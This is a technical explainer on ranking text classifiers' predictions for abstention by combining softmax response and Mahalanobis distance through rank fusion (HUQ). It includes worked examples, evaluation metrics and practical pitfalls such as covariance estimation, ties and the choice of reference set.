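# Combining Mahalanobis distance and softmax uncertainty by rank in text classifiers

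## Why an abstaining text classifier needs two uncertainty signals

In selective classification, the system may withhold its least certain predictions, for example to pass them to a person. It needs a classifier, a score that estimates how far to trust each prediction, and a threshold on the score beyond which it abstains. The score is the hardest part to get right, because abstaining removes the classifier's mistakes only if the score ranks them among the least certain predictions.

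The standard example of an abstaining classifier is a toxicity filter that labels user comments as toxic or neutral and sends the doubtful ones to human moderators. A wrong label either removes a legitimate comment or leaves abuse standing, and moderators have time for only a small share of the traffic. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark for this setup in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussion comments, ran them on about a million comments from news sites, and simulated a moderator who always gives the right label. Sending the most uncertain comments for review consistently beat the common practice of sending those with the highest toxicity scores. This makes sense, since a moderator who reads a comment with a toxicity score of 0.99 will mostly just confirm the label.

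### Two kinds of uncertainty, two kinds of mistake

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic types. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives a general introduction to the distinction.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. For example, two raters may interpret the same comment or guidelines differently and so assign different labels. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, it would remain even with perfect knowledge of how the labels arise. More comments of the same sort do not reduce it, but more information about each comment, such as the thread it replies to, might.

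Epistemic uncertainty arises when the training data contain too few examples like the input, and it should shrink as the training data grow. Kivlichan and colleagues give the example of neologisms and misspellings that never appeared in the training comments.

Text classifiers make mistakes on both ambiguous and unfamiliar posts. An ambiguous post lies near the boundary between the classes, where a small change of wording would flip the label. An unfamiliar post may be far from the boundary, but the training data contains no comparable examples. *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method HUQ, gives real examples of both. HUQ uses two scores. Softmax response (SR) is one minus the highest class probability that the classifier outputs, so a high value means the classifier is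 uncertain. Mahalanobis distance (MD) is the distance from an input's embedding, the vector that represents the text in the network, to the nearest class centre, scaled by the covariance of the training embeddings. A high value means the input is unfamiliar.

One post in the paper's examples tells another user to learn to type and calls him a moron. The classifier labelled it toxic, but the dataset labels it neutral, which many readers would dispute and which looks like label noise. SR was higher for this post than for 93% of the test set, while MD was higher than for only 16%. The classifier also mislabelled a one-line joke about Ebola, for which MD was higher than for 74% of the test set and SR higher than for only 30%. A moderator who reviewed posts in order of just one of these scores, starting with the most uncertain, would reach one of the two mistakes early and the other late, if at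 all.

Both scores also raise false alarms. The classifier correctly labelled the sentence "He was really scared" as neutral. The sentence's SR was higher than that of only 1% of the test set, but its MD was higher than that of 62%.

### The two-moons picture

The HUQ paper shows the geometry on two moons, a toy dataset of 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents, one per class. Vazhentsev and colleagues coloured the plane around the crescents by each score. SR and the closely related entropy of the class probabilities assign high uncertainty to the strip between the crescents. MD and a variant of it, Robust Density Estimation (RDE), separate the region of the training data from the empty space around it, but they assign low uncertainty to the strip.

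SR misses the empty space because a softmax divides a total probability of one among the known classes and cannot assign any of it to "neither". A point far out on one side of the boundary therefore tends to get a high probability for that side's class, even if no training example is nearby. MD fails in the strip because plenty of training data is close by, so the distance is small, and the distance to the nearest centre does not show whether a second class is almost as near. The combined HUQ score marks both regions. This two-dimensional toy example suits the argument well because its two danger zones are clearly separated, but it cannot show how often either failure happens in text.

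With real data, matching SR to aleatoric uncertainty and MD to epistemic uncertainty is only an approximation. HUQ makes the common assumption that total uncertainty is the sum of the two. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that no exact split exists. It cites experiments in which aleatoric estimators detected out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data) about as well as epistemic estimators did, and epistemic estimators predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds that the field needs more than these two concepts and that researchers use the terms in different ways. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work treated SR as a measure of total uncertainty, and they claim only that in practice it mostly reflects the aleatoric part.

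These objections count against the labels more than against the combination. An abstaining classifier needs two scores that put different mistakes near the top of the list, and one can measure whether they do. Neither score has to be a pure measure of one thing.

### Coverage, selective risk and AUC-RC

Coverage is the share of predictions the system keeps, and selective risk is the error among them. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the uncertainty score is good, also lowers selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits to 2010 work by El-Yaniv and a co-author. The area under the curve, AUC-RC, summarizes it in one number, where lower is better.

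To compute it, sort n predictions from least to most uncertain and write ℓᵢ = 1 if the i-th prediction in that order is a mistake and 0 if it is correct. Keeping the first k predictions gives coverage k/n and selective risk

rₖ = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₖ) / k.

AUC-RC is then the mean of r₁, …, rₙ. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this mean as an estimate of the expected error at a randomly chosen coverage.

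Suppose a filter labels five posts, A to E. It gets A, B and C right but mislabels D, which is ambiguous, and E, which is unfamiliar. A good uncertainty score orders the posts A, B, C, D, E from least to most uncertain, which puts both mistakes at the end. SR alone would produce roughly the bad order E, A, B, C, D if the classifier gave E a very high probability for the wrong class.

| Posts kept | Coverage | Selective risk, good ordering | Selective risk, bad ordering |
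|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0/1 = 0 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | 40% | 0/2 = 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 60% | 0/3 = 0 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 4 | 80% | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 5 | 100% | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Sum | | 0.65 | 2.48 |
| Mean (AUC-RC) | | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The classifier and its two mistakes are the same in both columns, so the difference comes only from E's place in the queue. E adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28 to the sum when it is at the front, but only 0.20 when it is at the back.

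Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AUC-RC puts excessive weight on high-confidence mistakes. They propose dividing the number of mistakes kept by the size of the whole dataset instead of by the number of predictions kept. On the five posts, this gives means of 0.12 for the good ordering and 0.24 for the bad one, a twofold difference, compared with a nearly fourfold difference under AUC-RC. In their benchmark of 13 confidence scores, the new metric substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five of six datasets. The HUQ experiments use AUC-RC, so a narrow win there might not hold under a different metric.

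AUC-RC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score, or replacing each with its position in the queue, leaves it unchanged. Perfectly calibrated probabilities are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good AUC-RC. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that recalibration cannot fix ranking errors if it preserves the order of the scores. Kivlichan and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, did not correlate well with the combined performance of the filter and its moderators. Because only order matters, SR and MD can also be combined by rank, even though they are on different scales.

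### Making the number comparable

The 2023 HUQ paper reports the sum of the selective risks, without dividing by n. It describes selective risk as the "total loss" of the kept predictions, but its published values are far too small for running totals of mistakes and fit averages. A sum over n thresholds grows with the test set. With ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model fine-tuned for each task, SR scored 70.97 on the hate-speech dataset ToxiGen and 3,529.31 on Amazon product reviews. This fiftyfold gap is mostly due to test set size, since ToxiGen has about 900 test texts and the Amazon set about 29,600. Per text, the figures are roughly 0.08 and 0.12.

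Dividing by n still leaves a difficulty, because a less accurate classifier has a higher AUC-RC however well its score orders the mistakes. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, where the revised method HUQ-2 first appeared, therefore place each result between two reference points for the same classifier on the same data:

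normalised AUC-RC = (AUC − AUC_random) / (AUC_perfect − AUC_random).

A random ordering scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1, so higher is now better. For the five posts, a random ordering has an expected selective risk of 0.40 at every coverage, so its mean is also 0.40. The good ordering is perfect, with a mean of 0.13. The bad ordering scores (0.497 − 0.40) / (0.13 − 0.40) = −0.36. SR also scored below zero on a real dataset of 190 picture descriptions with anxiety labels. Its score of −0.29 (standard deviation 0.15 over five training runs) is worse than rejecting texts at random. That figure covers only the part of the curve where the system rejects at most 50% of inputs, which the team emphasises because few real users could accept a higher rejection rate.

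Normalising AUC-RC makes results comparable across datasets but does not address the objection from Traub and colleagues. It shifts and rescales the metric, which still gives heavy weight to confident mistakes.

### How the two signals came together

SR was already an established score for selective classification when Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the Mahalanobis detector in 2018 to catch out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial attacks. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) applied the detector to text and to transformers, the family of networks that includes ELECTRA. However, finding unfamiliar text is a different task from finding misclassified text. By 2022, Vazhentsev and others had run a broad comparison of methods for finding misclassified text, and some combinations of distance scores with regularised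 training looked promising.

MD alone can do worse than SR on ambiguous tasks. In the 2023 experiments with ELECTRA, MD's AUC-RC was less than half of SR's on ParaDetox, a toxicity dataset (11.82 against 27.17; lower is better). On the Amazon reviews, where the classes are star-like grades that overlap, MD's was about a third higher (4,692.51 against 3,529.31). These unnormalised sums can be compared because each comparison is within one dataset. To choose a single score, a practitioner would need to know in advance which kind of mistake dominates.

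The closest earlier attempt to use both signals was Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti and colleagues, which measures epistemic uncertainty with a density score from the embeddings and aleatoric uncertainty with the softmax output. Once an input counts as out-of-distribution, DDU uses only the density score. Mukhoti and colleagues worked mostly with images and reported no results for selective classification. Vazhentsev and colleagues argued that many inputs fall between in-distribution and out-of-distribution, in regions with little training data where the softmax output still carries some information. They proposed ranking inputs by each score, then using the softmax rank alone where the training data are dense and a weighted sum of the two ranks elsewhere.

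## Computing both scores from one trained classifier

One fine-tuned classifier supplies both scores in a single pass over a new text. SR uses the class probabilities at the output. MD uses the embedding from one layer earlier and a summary of the training embeddings, which is computed once after training.

The pipeline that Vazhentsev and colleagues describe in their medical paper runs in this order:

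1. Fine-tune a pre-trained transformer on the labelled training texts in the usual way.
2. Run the training texts through the finished classifier and store each one's embedding from the penultimate layer, the last layer before the class scores.
3. Fit the density score. For MD, this means averaging the embeddings of each class to get its centre, and computing one covariance matrix from the deviations of all training embeddings from their own class centres.
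4. For a new text, compute SR from the class probabilities and MD from the embedding.

Between the third and fourth steps, the team also scores a validation set to tune the fusion.

The first step does not optimize the uncertainty scores. In the 2023 experiments, Vazhentsev and colleagues chose the learning rate, number of epochs and other training settings by accuracy alone. The second step can use a subset of the training texts. The medical team used a subsample of 300,000 from a collection of nine million outpatient records.

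MD depends heavily on how fine-tuning changes the embeddings. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* compared the transformer RoBERTa with a smaller convolutional network on requests to dialogue systems. Fine-tuned RoBERTa's embeddings formed tight, well-separated clusters, one for each class, while the convolutional network's class centres lay closer together in direction. The paper measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen in-domain text gets a lower score than a randomly chosen out-of-domain one. On the SNIPS dataset, MD had a higher AUROC than the softmax score with RoBERTa (97.6% against 95.3%) but a lower one with the convolutional network (87.1% against 93.7%).

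The extra computation is small. In the 2023 timings, scoring the Amazon test set took 77.8 seconds with SR and 82.3 seconds with MD. The paper gives the overhead as below 5%, but its timings show about 3% to 7% on seven datasets and 19% on 20 News Groups. That dataset has 20 classes, and MD needs a distance to every class centre.

### The formulas

Write p_c(x) for the probability that the classifier gives class c, and h(x) for the embedding of text x. The two softmax scores are

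SR(x) = 1 − max_c p_c(x)

entropy(x) = −Σ_c p_c(x) log p_c(x).

Entropy, like SR, is high when the classifier is uncertain. For MD, let N be the number of training texts and N_c the number in class c. The class centres and the shared covariance matrix S are

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i in class c} h(xᵢ)

S = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in class c} (h(xᵢ) − μ_c)(h(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ

and the score is

MD(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

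The inverse matrix S⁻¹ divides the squared displacement along each direction of spread by the variance of the training embeddings in that direction. The formula gives a squared distance. Some papers take the square root, which leaves the order of the texts unchanged, but changing the sign reverses it. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) defines its confidence score as the negative of the expression above, so code that follows this convention gives high values to familiar inputs.

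Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason for sharing one covariance matrix among the classes. Suppose that each class's embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution around its centre, all with covariance S, and that π_c is the share of texts in class c. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of class c given h is, up to a constant that is the same for all classes,

−½ hᵀS⁻¹h + μ_cᵀS⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + log π_c.

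The first term does not involve c, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The rest is linear in h, which is the form of a softmax output layer. The cancelled term grows without limit as an embedding moves away from the training data in any direction. MD includes this term, so under this model it contains information that the softmax probabilities lack.

Gaussian classes imply a softmax classifier, but the converse is false. In *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers*, Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues (2023) point out that ordinary classification training does not enforce Gaussian classes, and that one class of images often forms several clusters. However, Lee and colleagues found that assigning images to the class with the nearest centre, by MD, was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier.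 This supports using the centres and the covariance matrix to describe the classes, but it is little evidence about the shape of the distribution far from the centres. Since only the order of the scores matters, the classes can be somewhat non-Gaussian without much harm.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a toxicity filter has two-dimensional embeddings and eight training texts. The four neutral texts lie at (−5, ±0.5) and (−1, ±0.5), and the four toxic texts at (1, ±0.5) and (5, ±0.5), so the class centres are (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Every text deviates from its centre by 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so S has variances 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the softmax probabilities come from the Gaussian model above with equal class sizes, the probability of "toxic" is 1/(1 + e^(−1.5h₁)), where h₁ is the first coordinate.

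| New text | Embedding | Euclidean distance to nearest centre | MD | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (−6, 0) | 3 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 0.0001 |
| Q | (−3, 2) | 2 | 4/0.25 = 16 | 0.011 |
| R | (0, 0) | 3 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 0.50 |

P is less familiar than Q by Euclidean distance, but more familiar by MD. P lies 1.5 standard deviations from the neutral centre, in a direction where neutral texts vary a lot, whereas Q lies four standard deviations away, in a direction where the training texts hardly vary. SR does not flag Q as unusual. It would stay at 0.011 however far Q moved along the second axis, because the class probabilities depend only on the first.

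R sits exactly between the classes and has the highest possible SR for two classes, but its MD is the same as P's.

Lee and colleagues also found this advantage in real embeddings. With an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, MD separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than Euclidean distance or the highest softmax probability did.

### Which layer to use

HUQ uses only the embedding from the penultimate layer. In image networks, earlier layers can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of house numbers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. MD on the final features detected 54.5% of the house numbers, while a weighted sum of MD scores from all layers detected 91.5%.

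*Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU* (2021), a paper on spoken language understanding, reports that applying the same multi-layer MD directly to text made out-of-domain detection much worse. Its own method uses only the layers between the last transformer layer and the classification layer. BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT differ in this part of the architecture, so "the penultimate layer" refers to a different component in each. Anyone reproducing a published result should check which one the code uses.

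These experiments measured the detection of unfamiliar inputs, not of mistakes, so they do not show which layer is best for an abstaining classifier. Using a single layer does have the practical advantage of leaving no layer weights to tune.

### When the covariance matrix is nearly singular

MD requires the inverse of S, which may not exist when there are few training texts. A covariance matrix estimated from n texts has rank at most n − 1. RoBERTa-base embeddings have 768 dimensions, so 60 texts can show variation in at most 59 directions. The usual workaround is a pseudoinverse, which gives zero weight to any direction without observed variance. If all eight training texts in the example had a second coordinate of zero, the pseudoinverse would give Q an MD of 0, the same as a text at the neutral centre. The score would then miss the kind of novelty it is supposed to detect. With slightly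 more texts than dimensions, the inverse exists, but some estimated variances are tiny by chance, and MD divides by them, so noise dominates the distance.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested the effect of the covariance estimate separately from the quality of the embeddings. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five texts per class from ROSTD, a dataset of dialogue requests, and then varied only the number of texts used to estimate the covariance matrix. AUROC was 85.0% with the 60 training texts and 98.9% with about 30,000 texts, and most of the gain came within the first 400. The embeddings were therefore already good enough, and the poor covariance estimate was making the distance less reliable.

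Nobody with 60 labelled texts has 30,000 more in reserve, so the practical remedy is shrinkage, which mixes S with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

S_shrunk = (1 − s)S + s · (tr(S)/d) · I.

Here d is the number of dimensions, tr(S)/d is the average variance, and s lies between 0 and 1. Shrinkage raises the smallest variances and lowers the largest. With s = 0.1, the variances in the example change from 4 and 0.25 to 3.81 and 0.44, so Q's MD falls from 16 to 9.1 while P's rises slightly to 2.4. With s = 1, all directions count equally and MD orders texts by Euclidean distance. In the example, P's MD exceeds Q's once s is above about 0.56, so heavy shrinkage discards the differences in variance that make MD useful.

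Talur and colleagues fixed s at 0.1. They also tried the Ledoit-Wolf estimator, which calculates s from the data, and an estimator that keeps only the diagonal of S. The three gave similar results.

| Training set | Texts used for S | AUROC, unregularised | AUROC, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD-coarse, 3 classes | 15 | 71.4% | 94.9% |
| SNIPS, 5 classes | 25 | 76.6% | 90.2% |
| CLINC150, 150 classes | 750 | 94.3% | 94.8% |
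| CLINC150, 150 classes | 1,500 | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Shrinkage stopped helping once the texts clearly outnumbered the dimensions. Most of the training sets in the 2023 HUQ experiments contain thousands of texts, but the five mental-health datasets in the medical paper have 190 to 557. With so few texts, a weak MD result may come from a poor covariance estimate rather than the density signal itself.

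Another remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first. Venkataramanan and colleagues standardise the embeddings, then apply principal component analysis (PCA), keeping enough components to explain 95% of the variance. Without standardising, PCA would discard the second axis in the example, because the first axis holds 98% of the raw variance, and Q would again look perfectly familiar.

### Spectral normalisation

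MD can only detect unfamiliarity that survives in the embedding. If the network maps an unusual text to the same point as an ordinary one, no covariance estimate will separate them. Ideally, distances between embeddings would stay within fixed multiples of distances between inputs:

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖, with L₁ > 0.

Mathematicians call this a bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower bound keeps different inputs from being mapped to nearly the same embedding, and the upper bound keeps trivial changes to an input from moving its embedding far. Venkataramanan and colleagues explain that an earlier method, SNGP, applies spectral normalisation to the network's weights to satisfy this condition, so that distances between embeddings reflect meaningful differences between inputs.

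The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Spectral normalisation rescales the matrix to keep that factor under a chosen limit. Vazhentsev and colleagues apply it only to the penultimate linear layer of the classification head, which is a much weaker measure than controlling the whole network. The limit caps how much that layer can stretch a vector, but the layer can still flatten some directions almost to zero. Rescaling finished embeddings would not help either, because S would shrink by the square of the same factor and MD would stay the same. Any benefit must come from the constraint's effect on training, or from a nonlinear function that follows the layer.

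The case for the single-layer version is therefore mainly empirical. The HUQ team adopted it because their 2022 comparison of methods had found spectral normalisation important for good results with density scores.

### Two replacements for MD

HUQ can use any density score in place of MD. The 2023 experiments also used RDE and DDU, which both give each class its own covariance matrix.

KiYoon Yoo and colleagues introduced RDE in 2022 to detect adversarial examples in text. RDE first reduces the dimension of the embeddings with kernel PCA, which works on similarities between examples and can capture curved structure. It uses a radial basis function kernel, so similarity decreases with distance. RDE then uses the Minimum Covariance Determinant method to estimate each class's covariance from only the most compact subset of its examples.

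The robust estimate protects against outliers such as garbled or mislabelled training texts. If the example had a fifth neutral text at (−3, 6), an ordinary estimate would move the neutral class's centre to (−3, 1.2) and raise the variance along the second axis from 0.25 to 5.96. Q's distance to the class would then drop from 16 to about 0.1, making Q look typical. An estimate from the most compact four of the five texts would exclude the outlier and return the distance to 16.

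When each class has its own covariance matrix, Mahalanobis distances to different classes are not directly comparable, because a class with a wide spread gives small distances over a large area. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) shows that one then needs the full Gaussian log-density, which includes log det S_c, a penalty for the size of the spread. Each matrix is also estimated from fewer examples than a shared one would be, which makes the singularity problem worse.

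DDU uses the full density. It fits a Gaussian mixture with one component per class, weighted by the class's share of the training set:

density(x) = Σ_c π_c · N(h(x); μ_c, S_c).

Both HUQ papers give this expression as DDU's uncertainty score. **It is a density, so it is high for familiar inputs and must be negated before ranking.** In the original eight-text example, the density is 0.052 at R, 0.026 at P and 0.00003 at Q, so ranking by the printed formula would make Q the least uncertain of the three. The negative logarithm gives 3.0, 3.7 and 10.5, which is the intended order, and avoids the extremely small values that densities take in hundreds of dimensions.

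The mistake seems to be only in the formula. On the Amazon reviews, ELECTRA's validation error was about 26%, so a random ordering of the 29,600 test texts would have an unnormalised AUC-RC of roughly 7,800. DDU scored 4,711, which is better than random and would be very unlikely if the score were reversed.

R and P have the same MD, but R's density is twice P's because both classes contribute to the density at the midpoint. A point between two classes can therefore have a higher density under DDU, and so be scored as more familiar, than a point on the outer edge of one class.

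### SR or entropy

With two classes, SR and entropy rank texts in the same order. If p is the higher of the two probabilities, SR is 1 − p, and both SR and entropy fall as p rises from 0.5 to 1. Choosing between them therefore cannot affect AUC-RC in a two-class toxicity filter, apart from ties caused by rounding.

SR and entropy can disagree when there are three or more classes, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the labels that the classifier did not choose. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives one review the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and another (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). SR is higher for the first review (0.5 against 0.4), but entropy is higher for the second (0.95 against 0.69), because its remaining probability is spread over two classes. If the probabilities are well calibrated, SR is the chance that the predicted label is wrong, so it is the more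 natural choice when all mistakes are equally bad.

Choosing between SR and entropy made little difference in the 2023 tests, except on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences in five sentiment grades. With ELECTRA and MD, HUQ's AUC-RC on SST-5 was 433.78 using SR and 444.49 using entropy, so SR was about 2.5% better. With BERT the two scores were nearly equal (464.64 and 464.90). Entropy was very slightly ahead with ELECTRA on the Amazon reviews, which also have five grades. A gap on one dataset with one model is weak evidence for a general rule, but SR is simpler and these results give no reason to replace it.

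With two classes, SR and entropy should score identically, and they do on all five of the medical paper's mental-health datasets. But on hospital mortality, which also has two classes, SR has a normalised AUC-RC of 0.38 and entropy has −0.27. One possible explanation is a reversed sign for entropy, since the paper's text describes smaller entropy as more uncertain, the opposite of what its formula gives. A quick way to catch a reversed sign before fusion is to check that both softmax scores rise on texts near the class boundary and that the density score rises on texts from an unrelated source.

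## Turning the two scores into comparable ranks

SR and MD have very different ranges. With two classes, SR cannot exceed 0.5. MD has no upper limit, and its typical size grows with the number of embedding dimensions. The average MD from each training text to its own class centre is exactly the number of dimensions, because S is computed from the same deviations that its inverse rescales. This average is 2 in the eight-text example and 768 for a classifier with 768-dimensional embeddings.

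Suppose a toxicity filter of that size gives one text an SR of 0.48 and an MD of 760, and another an SR of 0.02 and an MD of 790. The sums are 760.48 and 790.02, so the second text counts as more uncertain, even though the filter is almost evenly split between the two classes on the first. For Gaussian embeddings in 768 dimensions, MD has a standard deviation of about 39, nearly 80 times the whole range of SR, so adding the raw scores is almost the same as using MD alone.

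Dividing MD by 1,000 creates the opposite problem, because its standard deviation falls to 0.04 and SR determines most comparisons. Some divisor in between would balance the two scores, but it would depend on the number of dimensions, the size of the training set and how confident the classifier is, so every new model would need its own.

Vazhentsev and colleagues avoid choosing a divisor by replacing each score with its rank. Ren, Luo and colleagues used ranks slightly before HUQ, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022). They added the percentile ranks of two scores to decide when a summarising or translating model should withhold its output. The scores were perplexity, which is high when the model assigns its own output a low probability, and a variant of MD.

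### The rank function

A rank needs a reference set, a stored collection of m examples whose scores u₁, …, uₘ are already known. The rank of a new score u is the number of reference scores below it. Dividing by m gives the normalised form:

rank(u) = (number of i with uᵢ < u) / m.

This is the empirical distribution function of the reference scores, except that the textbook version also counts scores equal to u. The density rank e is this function applied to MD, and the softmax rank a is the same function applied to SR. Both run from 0 to 1, so the original units no longer affect the weighted sum (1 − α)e + αa, where the fusion weight α is between 0 and 1.

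Take a reference set of ten texts:

| Reference text | SR | MD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 742 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 815 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 768 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 731 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 790 |
| 6 | 0.030 | 755 |
| 7 | 0.080 | 803 |
| 8 | 0.170 | 779 |
| 9 | 0.310 | 748 |
| 10 | 0.440 | 862 |

Two new texts arrive. X is ambiguous, with an SR of 0.35 and an MD of 760. Y is unfamiliar, with an SR of 0.003 and an MD of 840.

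1. Nine reference texts have an SR below 0.35, so X has a softmax rank of 0.9.
2. Four have an MD below 760 (texts 1, 4, 6 and 9), so X has a density rank of 0.4.
3. Two have an SR below 0.003, so Y has a softmax rank of 0.2.
4. Nine have an MD below 840, so Y has a density rank of 0.9.

With α = 0.5, X scores 0.65 and Y scores 0.55, so X goes to the moderator first. The raw sums are 760.35 for X and 840.003 for Y, which would put Y first whatever their SR values.

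### What ranking keeps and what it loses

Vazhentsev and Khamadeev point out in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification improved classification accuracy for ambiguous texts* that ranking keeps the order of each score, so each method on its own works as before. Strictly, this holds only when the texts being ranked are themselves the reference set. With a separate reference set, two new texts whose scores fall between the same two reference scores get the same rank. In the example, MDs of 820 and 860 both get a rank of 0.9.

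Any increasing transformation of a score preserves the ranks if it is also applied to the reference set. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration that divides the class scores by a constant before the softmax, is such a transformation of SR when there are two classes. With three or more classes, it can change which of two texts has the higher SR, and therefore can change the ranks.

Ranking discards the size of the gaps between scores. In the reference set, moving from an MD just above 742 to just above 748 raises the rank by 0.1, and so does moving from just above 815 to just above 862, a step about eight times as large. This is harmless if most of the gap reflects how MD happens to spread, but it discards useful information if a text at 860 is much more likely to be misclassified than one at 820.

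The loss is most serious beyond the largest reference score. A text with an MD of 900 and a text with an MD of 9,000 both get a density rank of 1. Suppose the second is in a language that the training data lacks, and the classifier confidently labels it neutral with an SR of 0.003. Its fused score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is below X's 0.65, and a higher MD would not raise it. A practitioner who expects such inputs can add a rule that sends everything above some very large MD to a person, whatever its fused score.

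### Ties and coarse steps

Fine-tuned classifiers often give probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to 1, making SR exactly zero. With two classes, this happens when the gap between the class scores before the softmax exceeds about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 8.3 in 16-bit arithmetic. All the affected texts then tie, even though the classifier's confidence was higher for some than for others.

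The exact definition of the rank matters when scores are tied. Suppose 40% of the reference texts have an SR of zero. If only lower scores are counted, a new text with an SR of zero gets a rank of 0, while a text with an SR just above zero gets 0.4. At α = 0.5, this negligible difference in SR changes the fused score by 0.2. Counting equal scores too gives both texts 0.4 and removes the jump. A common compromise is to count each tied score as half.

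It is better to prevent the ties by computing SR as the sum of the probabilities of all classes except the predicted one. This preserves small differences that are lost to rounding when the code subtracts the predicted class's probability from 1. The code can also compare the logarithm of that sum, which works even when the probabilities are too small to store.

A small reference set also creates ties, because ten examples allow only 11 different ranks. If a team held out 20% of a dataset of 190 texts, the size of the smallest mental-health dataset in the medical study, it would have 38 reference texts and ranks in steps of about 0.026. Sampling error is a bigger worry. For a text whose true rank is 0.5, the estimated rank would have a standard error of 0.08 with 38 reference texts, compared with 0.016 with 1,000. Every new text shares the same reference set, so this error doesn't reverse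 the order of texts on either score, but it does change how much a given difference in MD counts relative to a given difference in SR.

### Which texts to rank against

The training set is a poor reference set, even though its embeddings are already stored, because its distances are too small. Each class centre is an average of the training texts in that class, so each text pulls its own centre towards itself. In a class with only one text, the centre is the text itself and the distance is zero. The covariance matrix also makes the distances too small, because it fits the chance variation of the training texts as well as the real variation.

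For Gaussian classes the size of the bias is known. With N training texts, C well-separated classes of N_c texts each, and d dimensions, the average MD is d on the training texts but

d · N(1 + 1/N_c) / (N − C − d − 1)

on new texts from the same source. With two classes and 768 dimensions, this gives:

| Training texts | Average MD, training texts | Average MD, new texts | Density rank of a typical new text |
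|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 768 | 1,251 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 768 | 832 | about 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 768 | 774 | about 0.56 |

With 2,000 training texts, almost every ordinary new text would be further out than the whole training set. Those texts would all get a density rank of 1, so SR alone would decide their order and the scale problem would return in another form. Real embeddings are not Gaussian and shrinkage reduces the gap, so these figures show how large the effect can be rather than what a particular classifier will do. Fine-tuning adds to the bias because it pulls the training texts towards their class clusters. It also raises the classifier's confidence in them, which makes their SR values too low as well.

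Held-out validation texts avoid the bias, as long as they weren't used to fine-tune the model or to estimate the centres and covariance. Vazhentsev and colleagues set aside 20% of the training set to tune HUQ. A split like this can also supply the reference scores, though it leaves less data for training.

The third option is to rank the test texts against one another. This needs no stored scores and has no training bias, but a text's score then depends on the rest of its batch. Suppose X and Y arrive in a batch with the ten texts in the table, and the counts exclude X and Y. X comes first, as before. If the batch also contains ten more texts, all with an SR below 0.003 and an MD between 760 and 840, X's ranks become e = 0.2 and a = 0.95, and Y's become e = 0.95 and a = 0.6. With α = 0.5, X scores 0.575 and Y scores 0.775, so Y now comes first although neither text has changed.

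Batch ranking also suits offline benchmarks better than live moderation, where comments arrive one at a time and may not form a batch. Ranking each comment against stored scores from a held-out reference set gives a rank of 0.95 a fixed meaning, although those scores can become outdated as the inputs change.

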